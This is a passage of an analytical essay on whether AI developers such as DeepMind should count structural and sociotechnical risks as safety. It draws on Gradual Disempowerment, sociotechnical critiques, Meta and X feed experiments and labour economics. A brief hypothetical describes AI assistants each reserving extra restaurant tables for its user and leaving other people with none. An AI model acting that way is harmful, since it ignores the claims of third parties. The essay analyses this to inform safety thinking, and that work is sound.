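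To limit AI's influence, Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions, restricting what AI systems may own and taxing AI revenue. They expect these measures to be mostly stopgaps, because each gives up some of AI's benefits and a country that adopts them alone may fall behind. The tax also makes the state depend on AI revenue, which they warn against. They would spend part of the money on subsidizing human work in key sectors, which might at least keep people in jobs where their refusal to cooperate still matters.

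To strengthen human influence, "Gradual Disempowerment" proposes faster and more representative democratic procedures, AI output that people can understand in fields such as law and science, AI delegates that faithfully represent people's interests, and better tools for forecasting and collective bargaining. A developer could build several of these without deciding how much automation a country should accept, so the argument that developers lack the legitimacy to make that decision has little force against building them.

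The most ambitious request in *Gradual Disempowerment* is for research on aligning a whole society of people and AI systems instead of one model at a time. The paper gives little detail on how to do this and acknowledges that nobody has a compelling picture of the goal. A commenter on the forum post that presented the paper wanted more concrete scenarios and suspected that direct work on particular problems would achieve more than "systemic" work.

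Two projects that Duvenaud described could make the argument easier to test. His co-author Deger Turan, who runs the forecasting platform Metaculus, is working with others on an index of gradual disempowerment. Duvenaud is working with Alec Radford, one of the creators of OpenAI's GPT models, and others to train a language model only on text from before about 1930. They can then ask it about 1940 and compare its predictions with what the newspapers printed. If a way of questioning the model works on the past, they can use it on a current model to predict the headlines of 2035. This is a good way to check forecasting methods, but only against decades in which employers and governments still needed people.

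## The objection from sociotechnical research

Kulveit and colleagues object to leaving structural risk out, but they accept that it is a separate problem, which sociotechnical researchers dispute. These researchers study a technology together with the people, organizations and institutions that use it, because its effects depend on all of them. In their view, nobody can find out whether an AI model is safe by examining only the model, so a developer can't divide risks into technical ones for its engineers and societal ones for everybody else.

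Suppose a hospital uses software that recommends drug doses, and 10 of every 1,000 recommendations are dangerous. Pharmacists check the recommendations and catch nine of the ten, so one dangerous dose reaches a patient. The developer then releases a version that makes only four dangerous recommendations per 1,000. The hospital trusts it more and gives each pharmacist more patients, and the hurried pharmacists catch only half of the errors. Two dangerous doses now reach patients instead of one, even though any test of the software alone would show a large improvement.

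### Five traps

In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019), the legal scholar Andrew Selbst and four colleagues described five traps that computer scientists fall into when they abstract a system from its setting. They were writing about fairness in machine learning, but the traps apply to safety too:

- *Framing*: engineers test the software and leave out the people who act on its output.
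- *Portability*: they reuse a tool in a setting for which nobody designed it.
- *Formalism*: they assume that a formula can capture a social idea such as fairness.
- *Ripple effect*: they overlook how a new tool changes the habits and values of the place that adopts it.
- *Solutionism*: they assume that the best remedy must be a technical one.

The developer of the dosing software fell into the framing trap by testing it without pharmacists, and into the ripple-effect trap by not expecting the hospital to change the pharmacists' workload. Selbst and his colleagues wanted engineers to include people as well as software within the boundary of a system, but didn't ask them to stop simplifying. Here, the developer would test the new version with pharmacists who have as many patients as the hospital plans to give them.

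### What a model can't see

*AI safety on whose terms?*, a 2023 editorial in *Science* by the philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, applied this kind of criticism to research on advanced AI. Lazar and Nelson noted that large companies were reportedly investing heavily in AI safety while cutting the teams that dealt with harms from existing products. They concluded that only a sociotechnical approach could truly limit the dangers of current or future systems.

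That November, Lazar helped organize a meeting between AI safety researchers and people who study fairness and accountability, described in Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024). According to the McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society, one of the hosts, he came away wanting to combine deep technical work with an equally strong understanding of incentives and power. That would add people and questions to developers' safety research without replacing the engineers' current work.

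The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor explain in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) why a model often lacks the information to determine whether a request is harmful. A phishing email might mention a real deadline and ask the reader to open an attachment. The harm lies in the attachment, which the model never sees. The email itself contains nothing malicious, so the only way to make a model refuse all such requests is to make it refuse to write emails.

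So they want most defenses against misuse to sit outside the model, like the email scanners that already catch phishing. They also want to change red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, so that it gives early warning of what criminals will soon be able to do. They think outsiders should lead it, because a developer gains little from discovering a misuse that it can't prevent. Companies that host models, in their view, should meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse.

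Their essay is mainly about misuse, which DeepMind treats as a technical problem. If they are right, misuse depends on its setting much as structural risk does, and DeepMind's line between the two doesn't separate technical problems from societal ones. But DeepMind's plan also includes monitoring and limits on access, so the criticism applies better to a developer that relies only on training models to refuse. The argument was also stronger for the chatbots of 2024 than it is for AI agents. An agent that writes the email, builds the fake login page and collects the passwords has enough information to refuse, though a careful criminal can split the job among several models.

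Narayanan and Kapoor allow a few exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used. Cullen O'Keefe replied in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the system or setting around it, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. Both sides accept that some safeguards belong in the model, and they differ mostly on how often.

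### Who has jurisdiction over safety

Kroll and colleagues, who compared AI companies with the car industry of the 1960s, take most of their evidence from disasters. In their account of Chernobyl, investigators found no component that had failed, and the operators insisted they had followed procedure. The reactor exploded because parts that worked as designed interacted in a way nobody had foreseen. Systems safety engineers therefore treat safety as a property of the whole system, including its managers and its budget. By that standard, many accidents count as structural harm under DeepMind's counterfactual test, including some that DeepMind would classify as mistakes.

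Sociotechnical researchers also describe how blame falls on the person closest to an accident. Prosecutors charged the safety driver in Uber's fatal 2018 test-car crash with negligent homicide, although Uber's engineers had switched off the car's emergency brake. Researchers call such a person a "moral crumple zone", who absorbs the blame for a whole system as the front of a car absorbs an impact, and in the hospital that person would be the pharmacist.

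Kroll and colleagues see the dispute as one about jurisdiction. When a company defines safety as something a benchmark can measure, its engineers become the people who decide what is safe, and experts on organizations and accidents lose their say. They compare this to Henry Ford and the New York planner Robert Moses, who used their technical authority to claim control over the social effects of what they built. This complicates the legitimacy argument for excluding structural risk, because on their view a company that decides which risks count as safety has already made a decision for society.

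DeepMind can answer that by leaving structural risk to others, it gives up authority over it. That is a fair answer for a single document, but it is less convincing if the technical team's tests are the only ones that can delay a product.

Kroll and colleagues suspect that narrow technical solutions persist partly because they are easier to measure. Developers' descriptions of their own models fit this explanation. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) collected the risks that developers list on model cards, the pages that describe models on the sharing site Hugging Face. Bias, toxic output and technical failures made up about 80% of the catalog. Fewer than 2% of the entries concerned socioeconomic or environmental harm, compared with 18% of the risks in a repository of research frameworks and 4% of the incidents in a database of news reports.

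Most of the cards had copied their risk sections from other cards, so these figures show developers' habits better than the views of any leading laboratory. The low share of news incidents also does not prove that researchers exaggerate. Rao and colleagues point out that slow harms make the news less often because they take longer to appear and are harder to trace.

Kroll and colleagues want developers to change how they are organized. Safety reviewers should be able to stop a launch, and critics inside the company need protection and real influence. Teams should record why they made each decision and rehearse failures.

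Their best example comes from the software industry. A company that promises to keep a website running 99.9% of the time has an "error budget" of about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. If outages use up the budget, engineers can delay new features, because managers agreed to the rule in advance. Managers can usually override the rule, but the company deliberately makes that difficult. An AI developer could adopt a similar budget for a slower harm, such as by limiting the share of users who say they can no longer do their work without its assistant.

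Error budgets work partly because outages cost companies money. Kroll and colleagues accept that where safety conflicts with a company's interests, the pressure has to come from outside, for example from regulators. The collective-action argument therefore still mostly holds for harms that companies profit from.

Their case is weakest on future AI. They reject questions about disasters from AI systems that don't exist yet, because they think such questions distract from real harms. But they also recommend the "premortem", in which a team imagines that its project has already failed and works out why. It would be odd to forbid that exercise for more powerful AI. In effect, they draw a boundary of their own that would exclude much of what worries Kulveit and colleagues.

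### Three layers at DeepMind

Researchers at DeepMind had made a similar criticism before the company published its technical plan. In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023) proposed evaluating each risk at three layers, each covering more of the setting than the last, with misinformation as their main example.

At the *capability* layer, evaluators test whether the system tends to produce false statements. They can run benchmarks, have people rate its answers, or try to provoke it into errors. This work shows what could go wrong, but not whether anyone will be misled.

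The *human interaction* layer covers what happens when people use the system. Whether they believe a false answer depends on who they are, why they asked and how clearly the product labels AI-made content. Evaluators need to study people to assess this layer, through experiments, user studies or monitoring of real use. Some effects, such as isolation from heavy use, may show up only after many sessions.

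The *systemic impact* layer covers society, the economy and the environment. For misinformation, evaluators ask whether people lose trust in shared media or public knowledge gets worse, which depends partly on whether a country has good fact-checkers. Their methods include pilot studies, staged releases, impact assessments, forecasts and simulations.

Some harms are too rare to detect at the lower layers. If an assistant convinces one user in 1,000 of a dangerous falsehood, a study with 500 participants has about a 60% chance of finding nobody misled. Among 500 million users, the same assistant would mislead 500,000.

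Weidinger and colleagues then surveyed the evaluations that researchers had already applied to generative AI, up to October 2023. Most tested only the model's output, and few assessed human interaction or systemic impact. Three quarters covered text, and the team found none for video. They also found few evaluations of socioeconomic harm or harm to human autonomy, which are close to what DeepMind calls structural in its plan.

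*Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (Rauh, Marchal and colleagues, 2024), a larger review by many of the same researchers, found the same gaps in more than 200 evaluations published between 2018 and the end of 2023. It also describes an example of the portability trap. Researchers built two sets of sentences to check whether a program could tell which person a pronoun referred to. Others then adopted them as general tests of bias, and developers of image generators later copied the idea. Of 95 evaluations of stereotyping and toxic content, 23% measured links between gender and occupation, while age, religion and disability got little attention.

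Weidinger and colleagues gave model developers the main responsibility for the capability layer. Companies that build applications are best placed to study human interaction, and governments, civic groups and other outsiders are often best placed to study systemic impact. A company that builds both the model and the product, such as Google, may be responsible for both capability and human interaction. Application companies also hold private data on how people use their products, so they are well placed to help evaluate systemic impact.

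Weidinger and colleagues, like Shah and colleagues in DeepMind's later plan, leave society-wide questions largely to public institutions. But they divide the work on each risk, so a developer has something to do on all of them, whereas the DeepMind plan puts each risk wholly in or out of scope.

For example, DeepMind's plan classifies emotional dependence on AI companions as a structural risk and therefore excludes it. Under the three-layer framework, DeepMind would test whether its model urges lonely users to keep talking, and study what happens to those users over several months. Public health agencies would look for changes in loneliness across the country. The plan thus omits two kinds of work that DeepMind's own researchers had assigned to companies like DeepMind.

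### When an assistant serves its user too well

The plan's examples of structural risk include other work from inside the company. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) examines AI that plans and acts on a person's behalf. Most of its 57 authors worked at Google DeepMind or Google Research. It covers manipulation, emotional attachment, trust, inequality, jobs and the environment, and treats many of these as matters that technical design and policy should address together.

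Gabriel and colleagues want an assistant to respond appropriately to the competing claims of users, developers and society. This idea of alignment is much wider than the plan's, which covers only the developer's intent.

Suppose 400 people each ask an AI assistant to book a restaurant table for Saturday in a town with 600 tables. If every assistant books one, everybody eats. If every assistant holds three so that its user can decide later, the first 200 users take all 600 tables and the other 200 get none. No assistant is misaligned by the plan's definition, because each did what its user and developer intended, but all of them are misaligned by the wider definition, because they ignored everyone else's claims. One developer could tell its assistants to hold only one table each, but its users might then lose out to people with pushier assistants.

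### Two meanings of "safety" in one company

DeepMind presents the two kinds of research as a division of labor. Google DeepMind (2024) introduced its Frontier Safety Framework as a complement to its alignment research and to Google's existing responsibility practices. The company's *Responsibility & Safety* page listed security on the path to AGI next to research on AI assistants. Allan Dafoe has contributed to both kinds of research, as a co-author of the assistants paper and the 2025 plan.

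The two groups also set different thresholds for harm. Shah and colleagues wrote about severe harm, whereas Rauh and colleagues deliberately used "safety" to mean the absence or successful mitigation of any danger or harm. Testing for severe misuse at the capability layer makes sense because, if one user in ten million is enough to cause a disaster, a widely available model that can help that user is dangerous almost regardless of how everyone else uses it. The harm from emotional dependence, by contrast, depends on how millions of ordinary people respond.

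So the two programs could be compatible. The *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* notes past conflict between the two communities but finds significant overlap in the outcomes they want. The word "safety" still matters, because funders and policymakers respond to it. According to *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), the field has growing influence with policymakers but no consensus on which research belongs to it. A developer that calls one program its safety plan and the other ethics may influence which of them governments take up.

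A fair division of labor would also let both kinds of research influence what the company releases. Weidinger and colleagues argued in 2023 that evaluations need real consequences and that results must reach decision-makers in time. DeepMind's capability tests have such consequences. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a summary of the latest version, a model that reaches a "tracked" capability level now triggers assessment and safeguards before it reaches the critical level. A finding that assistants were making a country's workers less skilled would trigger nothing in that framework, because a loss of skill among workers isn't a model capability.

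Outsiders can't easily tell whether a systemic finding has ever changed a DeepMind release, since companies seldom publish all their reasons for delaying one. Such findings also tend to arrive late. Weidinger and colleagues cite the Collingridge dilemma, in which evaluations of a technology become more accurate over time but less able to change it. They think the dilemma is less severe for software, because a company can update a product after release. A systemic finding might therefore be more useful as a reason to change or withdraw a product than as a condition for launching it.

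DeepMind has moved somewhat in this direction. In 2025 it added harmful manipulation to the framework, and a developer can hardly measure that danger without studying people.

### Where to draw the boundary

The developers' best reply is that engineers have to limit what they study. The dosing software's effects depend on pharmacists' workloads, which depend on the hospital's budget, which depends on insurance law. A team that had to study all of these would never finish a test, and a test needs something fixed to examine.

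The critics concede part of this. Weidinger and colleagues accept that evaluation will always miss some harms, especially small effects with poorly understood causes. Kroll and colleagues write that an analysis is valid only within its own frame. They add that a more detailed frame can be more misleading, because people are more likely to take a passing result as proof that the system is safe.

They propose drawing the boundary around a harm instead of a product. They recommend STAMP, a method the engineer Nancy Leveson developed for studying accidents. Analysts begin by naming the losses they want to prevent, then map who controls what, including managers and regulators, and what information each one gets. Then they look for conditions that could lead to a loss and, if possible, redesign the system so that those conditions can't arise.

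In the hospital, the loss is a dangerous dose, and the condition to prevent is a pharmacist approving a dose without time to think. For the riskiest drugs, the developer could make the software hide its recommendation until the pharmacist has entered a dose. This analysis covers the pharmacists but not insurance law, and it doesn't require the developer to run the hospital. Kroll and colleagues consider it an open question whether STAMP will work as well for AI, which learns its behavior from data instead of following written procedures.

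*The Social Responsibility Stack* (Basir, 2025) proposes turning social values into limits that engineers can enforce. When a hospital uses AI to decide which patients to see first, fairness might mean that the share of urgent cases it misses can't differ between groups by more than two percentage points. If the system missed 4% in one group and 9% in another, the hospital would have to review it or return to an earlier version.

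This is the kind of testable target that developers say they need, but it risks the formalism trap, because a hospital could meet the limit and still treat people unfairly. It is also little help with harms that nobody can yet measure, such as a society's loss of influence over its government. That gap is a good reason for DeepMind to hesitate at the systemic layer, but not a reason to skip a six-month study of how one assistant affects its users.

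## Can one firm's design choices change society? The evidence from social media

When critics blamed Facebook for political polarization, the company gave much the same answer that DeepMind's team now gives about structural risk. It said that the causes lay mostly in society and that the remedies needed rules no company should write alone. Researchers, reporters and juries have since tested parts of that answer.

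### Facebook's defense

Nick Clegg, then Facebook's vice president of global affairs, gave the company's fullest defense in *You and the Algorithm* (2021). He compared the Facebook feed to a dinner for which one partner shops and the other cooks. Users choose the ingredients (their friends, pages and groups), and Facebook's ranking system decides what to serve first. He called this "a dynamic partnership between people and algorithms".

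Clegg cited Stanford research on nine countries over 40 years. In some, polarization was rising before Facebook existed, and in others it fell while Facebook use grew. Other researchers had found that polarization in the United States grew most among the groups least likely to use social media. Politics made up only about 6% of what Americans saw on Facebook. Polarizing messages also spread on apps such as WhatsApp and iMessage, which don't rank messages. It would be easier to blame algorithms, he wrote, "but there are deeper and more complex societal forces at play."

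He conceded that Facebook's managers set the rules of the ranking system, but denied that they gained from anger, arguing that advertisers don't want their brands next to hateful posts. He also asked for elected lawmakers to set ground rules because "agreeing on what constitutes the collective good is very hard indeed", which is a version of the legitimacy argument.

Much of Clegg's argument holds up. NYU Stern's *Fueling the Fire* (2021), a report critical of the platforms, concluded that Facebook, Twitter and YouTube are not the original or main cause of American polarization, which long predates them. But it also concluded that using them makes polarization worse. Clegg's evidence is mostly about what started the problem, which doesn't settle how much a company could reduce it. A company's design choices can affect how severe polarization becomes even if the company isn't the main cause.

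### Thirty points for a comment

In January 2018, Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook's feed would favor "meaningful social interactions" between friends and family. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal report based on internal company documents, describes how Facebook scored these interactions. A like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned five, and a significant comment earned 30, with multipliers for how close the people were.

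Before the multipliers were applied, a holiday photo with 200 likes and two real comments would score 260 points, while a post insulting some group, with 20 likes and 40 comments from people arguing about it, would score 1,220.

Publishers and politicians noticed the change in Facebook's ranking. Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that the feed rewarded divisive material and that his staff felt pressure to make bad content. Facebook's researchers reported in April 2019 that one Polish party's social media team had raised its share of negative posts from half to 80% and blamed the ranking change. Spanish parties told the researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. The parties said they tried to avoid such attacks, but "you use what works".

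These accounts come from people with an interest in blaming Facebook, and parties have other reasons to campaign harshly. But the researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India, and the company's data scientists agreed that the change had unhealthy effects on politics and news.

The Polish case looks like a collective-action problem. A party that stayed polite would lose attention to ruder rivals, so each party had a reason to be rude even if all of them disliked the result. Neither firm in the two-firm game could change the payoffs, but here one company set them and could have changed them for every party in Poland at once. The harm came from interactions among many actors, but a change to one system might have prevented much of it.

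Facebook had possible fixes. Its data scientists found that false content spread less when the feed gave less weight to how far a post was likely to travel through chains of reshares. The company made that change for civic and health information in the spring of 2020. When Anna Stepanov, who led the team, proposed extending it, Zuckerberg was open to testing it but unwilling to launch it if it reduced engagement much, according to her memo. In August 2021 Facebook said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts.

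Clegg had presented the 2018 change as a sacrifice that cut use by 50 million hours a day. Time on the platform did fall, but Hagey and Horwitz found another motive in the documents. Likes, comments and reshares had been declining, and staff feared that people would eventually leave. The change slowed the fall in comments and had a mostly positive effect on the number of people using Facebook each day. Andy Stone, a Facebook spokesman, responded to the reporting with "Is a ranking change the source of the world's divisions? No." He was probably right, but the company's own staff had made a narrower complaint, that the ranking made the platform angrier.

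### Three months on Facebook and Instagram

Academics and Meta, Facebook's parent company, ran a set of experiments around the 2020 US election to measure how a feed affects its readers, which internal memos can't show. They began publishing the results in July 2023. The lead academics controlled the analysis, and Meta didn't pay them and couldn't block publication.

*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which some Facebook and Instagram users got a feed with the newest posts first. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and more untrustworthy content, but their polarization and political attitudes did not detectably change.

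Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, tested the "echo chamber" theory, that people grow more extreme by hearing mainly from their own side. From September 24 to December 23, 2020, they reduced how much 23,377 users saw from friends, pages and groups with similar politics. These sources made up 36% of what those users saw, compared with 54% in the control group. The researchers found no measurable effect on eight measures, including hostility toward the other party and belief in false claims, and could rule out any change of more than 0.12 standard deviations, roughly the distance between the 50th and 55th percentiles. A third experiment, which removed reshared posts, also left attitudes unchanged, according to the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*.

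Clegg later cited this research in a book and wrote that there was little evidence that key features of Meta's platforms "alone" cause harmful polarization between parties. Tech Policy Press' *In New Book, Nick Clegg Can't Stop Spinning Meta* objected to the word "alone" because serious critics describe social media as a contributor, not the only cause.

The control group was also a problem. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) pointed out that Meta made 63 emergency "break-glass" changes to the ordinary feed around the election to limit false claims of voter fraud. Guess and colleagues had reported that the ordinary feed contained 41% less untrustworthy content than the chronological one. Using other data from Meta, Bagchi's team found that the untrustworthy share of news views fell by about 24% during a period that overlapped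 with the experiment. Much of the ordinary feed's advantage may therefore have come from measures that Meta later withdrew.

This criticism weakens the finding about misinformation more than the finding about polarization. But if the emergency measures also made the ordinary feed calmer, the experiment would have understated how much people gain by switching away from the usual feed. The experiment on like-minded sources ran on the same dates and has the same weakness.

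If Bagchi and colleagues are right about the cause, a single firm, Meta, reduced the country's exposure to untrustworthy news within weeks through its emergency measures. It then reversed them, and some employees attributed the reversal to the company's wish to grow.

In *Extremism is bad for our business* (2021), Facebook dismissed research cited by a newspaper because the data came from the months before the 2020 election, when polarization was unusually high, and might not apply to other periods or countries. The same objection applies to Meta's experiments.

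### Two experiments on X

Later researchers studied X, formerly Twitter, without the company's help. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues asked 1,256 American partisans to install a browser extension that could reorder their feeds (*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025). A language model checked political posts for eight signs of hostility to the other party or to democracy, such as support for undemocratic practices. Posts with at least four of these signs made up about a tenth of what participants saw.

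After three days of ordinary use, the extension pushed these posts far down the feed for some participants and added more of them for others. A week later, the first group felt 2.1 degrees warmer toward the other party than its control group did, on a scale from 0 to 100. The second group felt 2.5 degrees colder than its own control group. The researchers compared each effect to about three years of change in American polarization.

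The effects could be much smaller than that, since the margin of error on the first runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees. Nobody knows how long they last, because the researchers surveyed people only the day after the experiment. Neither change to the feed significantly affected how long people stayed on X or how often they liked and reposted. A week-long test could miss small drops in use, but the result suggests that a less hostile feed may cost a company less than a chronological one.

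Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested X's own ranking in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In the summer of 2023 they paid 4,965 American users to stay on either the ranked feed or the chronological one for about seven weeks. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, those who switched to the ranked one moved 0.12 standard deviations to the right on an index of all the policy and news questions. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to put Republican priorities such as immigration and crime first, and 7.4 points more likely to view Ukraine's president negatively. Switching the ranking off changed none of these views, and neither switch affected party loyalty or hostility toward the other party.

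Gauthier and colleagues think the ranking has a lasting effect through the accounts people follow. The ranking showed activists more often than the chronological feed did, and news organizations 58% less often. People who switched to it began to follow conservative activists, whose posts they would still see after turning it off. But the evidence on switching the ranking on comes from only about 1,200 people. They had all earlier chosen the chronological feed, the less common setting, and may respond to a feed differently from everyone else.

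### Why the results differ

The studies' findings conflict less than their headlines suggest. Nyhan's team changed whose posts people saw, which removed only about one uncivil post a day from a feed of about 260. Piccardi's team targeted hostile posts directly and moved an average of 85 a day lower in the feed, though the median was 22. The two teams defined hostility differently, but the second experiment was clearly a much stronger test of whether hostile posts polarize people.

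It also matters whether a change adds something or takes it away. Meta's experiments took something away from people who had used its platforms for years. Nyhan and colleagues acknowledged that their design could not capture the cumulative effects of those years, and that adding like-minded content might do more than removing it. If Gauthier's team is right about followed accounts, people can keep an opinion after losing the feed that led them to it. If the team is right, that would also help explain why an earlier experiment, in which people left Facebook altogether for four weeks in 2018, reduced polarization on political issues.

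The platforms also differ. Politics made up about 7% of the median Facebook user's feed in 2020 but 32% of what Piccardi's participants saw on X, partly because his team recruited people with political feeds. X's ranking reflects its owner's choices, so it is a poor guide to how Instagram ranks posts.

None of these experiments measured effects on society as a whole. Suppose a ranking change makes every party campaign more harshly, on television as well as online, and this cools everyone's feelings toward the other side by four degrees. Each person's own feed cools them by one more degree. Researchers who give 1,000 people a gentler feed will find a difference of only one degree, because the harsher campaigns affect those people and the control group equally. The Polish parties described this kind of effect.

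An experiment on individual users can also overstate the effect of changing the whole platform. If X made everyone's feed less hostile, activists might learn to write hostile posts that the language model misses, or move to another platform, and the benefit Piccardi's team found would shrink. So multiplying the effect on one person by the number of users doesn't give a reliable estimate of the effect on society.

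Comparing whole countries, as Clegg did, captures effects that everyone shares, but countries differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of one feed. Asterisk's *Scapegoating the Algorithm*, a skeptical essay, mentions a review of nearly 500 studies that found suggestive evidence linking digital media to declining political trust and growing polarization. Such links can't show how much of the change the platforms caused. A better test, which only the platform can run, would introduce a new ranking in some regions before others and then track parties and newspapers as well as users.

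*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) gives some support to Clegg's dinner comparison. It compared the feeds of 715 American users with the values those users said they held, and traced the mismatch to tensions in what people engage with. Users do help shape their feeds, but the company decides to treat a click as a request for more. It could instead ask people what they want, as Clegg said Facebook had begun to do with surveys.

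### What a court can hold a company responsible for

On March 25, 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had harmed a child. Campaigners celebrated the verdict, along with one reached in New Mexico the day before (Common Dreams, *'Earthquake for Big Tech'*, 2026). The plaintiff, now a young woman, said she became addicted to the platforms as a child and that the addiction damaged her mental health. The jury blamed designs that kept users hooked and awarded $6 million. In June the judge refused to overturn the verdict (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026), and in July both companies appealed (WJNO, *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict*, 2026).

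US law generally shields platforms from liability for what their users post, but a lawsuit over a platform's design avoids that obstacle. It also greatly weakens the defense that society is to blame. California courts ask whether a company's conduct was a substantial factor in an injury, and it can be a substantial factor without being the only cause.

The sum is small for companies of this size. Facebook took in $86 billion in 2020, or $6 million about every 37 minutes. The verdict matters more because it could influence other lawsuits.

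A lawsuit like the young woman's is little help with polarization. Her lawyers could connect her injury to products she had used. A Polish voter who finds politics nastier than it was in 2017 has also lost something, but no more than other voters have, and Facebook's role is less direct because party staff chose to write the nasty posts. A court can compensate a person for an injury, but it has no obvious way to compensate a country for a worse public debate. By DeepMind's counterfactual test, the young woman's injury isn't structural, since a safer design by the companies whose products she used might have prevented it.

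Legislation can address harms that lawsuits can't. The European Union's Digital Services Act of 2022 requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the risks that their design poses to elections and public debate, and to take reasonable measures against them. Fines can reach 6% of a company's worldwide turnover. Regulators don't have to prove that a platform harmed any particular voter. A single firm can meet these duties even when it can't solve the problem alone.

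Bagchi and colleagues think this law, and a similar proposal in the United States, could let independent researchers audit platforms if governments enforce them properly. Meanwhile, they saw researchers' access to data getting worse. X and Reddit had restricted their data, and Facebook had not updated the dataset behind Bagchi's analysis since 2022.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

The evidence on defaults applies well to AI assistants. In the X experiment, 76% of participants were using the ranked feed, X's default, when they joined the experiment. AI assistants also have defaults that most people will probably never change, such as how readily the assistant agrees with them or whether it ends each answer with a suggestion to continue.

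Scale matters for AI too, since a change too small for any one user to notice can still affect millions of people. A developer can look for such effects by randomly assigning users to different versions of its product, as Meta did.

Outsiders would find it harder to study the effects of design choices in AI than in social media. On social media, they can read public posts, and Piccardi's team could reorder a feed from inside a browser. Conversations with an AI assistant are private, and each one is different. The 63 emergency changes show how badly a study can go wrong when a company doesn't disclose what it altered, and an AI developer can also update a model without disclosing it.

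An AI developer has a weaker excuse than Facebook had in one respect. Clegg could point out that friends and pages wrote the posts and Facebook only ranked them. An AI assistant writes its own answers, so although the user chooses the question, the developer has far more influence over the reply.

The comparison with social media is much weaker for AI's effects on work. A feed does one job, and Facebook could cut the value of a comment in its ranking from 30 points to 15 for nearly three billion people without asking them. A general-purpose model does many jobs, from writing software to talking with lonely people, and no single number controls its effect on society. The same skill that helps an accountant finish early also lets an employer manage with fewer accountants. If one developer withheld that skill, the employer could buy it from a rival. People can't leave Facebook as easily, because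 their friends use it.

The social media evidence is most useful for products in which the company controls the whole experience, such as companions and assistants that people consult about politics or their private lives. For these products, the claim that one firm can't change anything looks wrong. When a thousand companies build bookkeeping software on one developer's model, much depends on what those companies do with the model.

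## Can product design decide whether AI assists or replaces people?

A company that sells a model to makers of bookkeeping software decides what to train the model to do, how often it stops to ask a person, and whether to charge per accountant or per finished set of books. The company doesn't decide how many accountants the software makers' customers employ. But some economists think choices like these help determine whether AI *augments* people, by helping them do a task, or *replaces* them, by doing the task instead. If they are right, developers have some control over a central step in the argument about gradual disempowerment, in which people lose economic influence because nobody needs their work.

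### The Turing Trap

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed testing whether a machine could pass for a human in conversation, and researchers have pursued human-like machines ever since. In *The Turing Trap*, Brynjolfsson (2022) argues that too many researchers pursue this goal. The better a machine copies what workers already do, the more easily an employer can replace them. Brynjolfsson calls this a trap because workers who have lost their bargaining power cannot improve their position.

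Part of the argument is that AI can change who owns knowledge. An experienced accountant knows things that an employer can't take away, so the employer has to pay the accountant well and listen to them. Once a model has learned the same things, a company can own, copy and sell that knowledge.

Brynjolfsson also thinks replacement creates less value. If an inventor in ancient Greece had automated every job of the time, including sheepherding and bloodletting, the Greeks would have had plenty of leisure and pottery but nothing like modern medicine. Most of the value economies have created since then comes from new goods and services.

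He blames excessive replacement on three groups. Researchers like to copy human abilities because they know the goal is achievable. Managers can use a machine for one task and measure the saving without reorganizing the business. Governments tax wages more heavily than capital. In 2021 the top US federal rate was 37% on wages and 20% on long-term capital gains, so a company that earns $1 billion with no employees generates far less tax than one that earns the same with a thousand.

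History mostly supports him. Jet engines let each pilot carry many more passengers, yet the number of pilots grew because cheaper flights attracted more travelers. But he grants that this pattern may not continue, and one piece of his evidence is dated. He cited a 2018 study that found no occupation, out of 950, in which machine learning could do every task, but the systems of that time could not write a working program or a long report.

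### Three tools for one mechanic

In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) call a technology pro-worker if it makes people's skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what they can do. They imagine three AI tools for aircraft maintenance. The first directs an untrained person step by step, so the airline no longer has to pay for a mechanic's expertise. The second advises a trained mechanic on tests and repairs, and creates practice cases. The third prepares aircraft mechanics to work on spacecraft, where expertise is scarce.

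Behind these examples is a sorting of technologies into five types, most of which the three economists illustrate with an electrician's work:

| Type of technology | Example | Effect on the value of expertise |
|---|---|---|
| Makes workers better at their current tasks | Electric cable stripper | Unclear |
| Makes existing machines better | Lighter, faster cable stripper | Unclear |
| Automates tasks | Cable-installing robot | Falls |
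| Lets less expert workers do experts' tasks | Blood oximeter | Rises for newcomers, may fall for experts |
| Creates new tasks | Fiber-optic cabling | Rises |

They count only the last type as clearly pro-worker. The tool that advises mechanics could still hurt the most experienced ones by letting beginners compete with them.

The economist Joshua Gans thinks the definition is nearly paradoxical. Expertise is valuable partly because it is scarce, so a tool that gives an ability to more people tends to lower the price of that ability. Universal schooling did this to reading and writing, yet people don't consider schools anti-worker. Gans also doubts that anyone can predict which type a product will turn out to be. An AI aid for teachers could make good teachers more valuable, or it could let more people do their job. He is right about prediction, so developers should measure what a product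 does to workers instead of trusting its label. But the airline's choice of tool would still matter a great deal to a mechanic.

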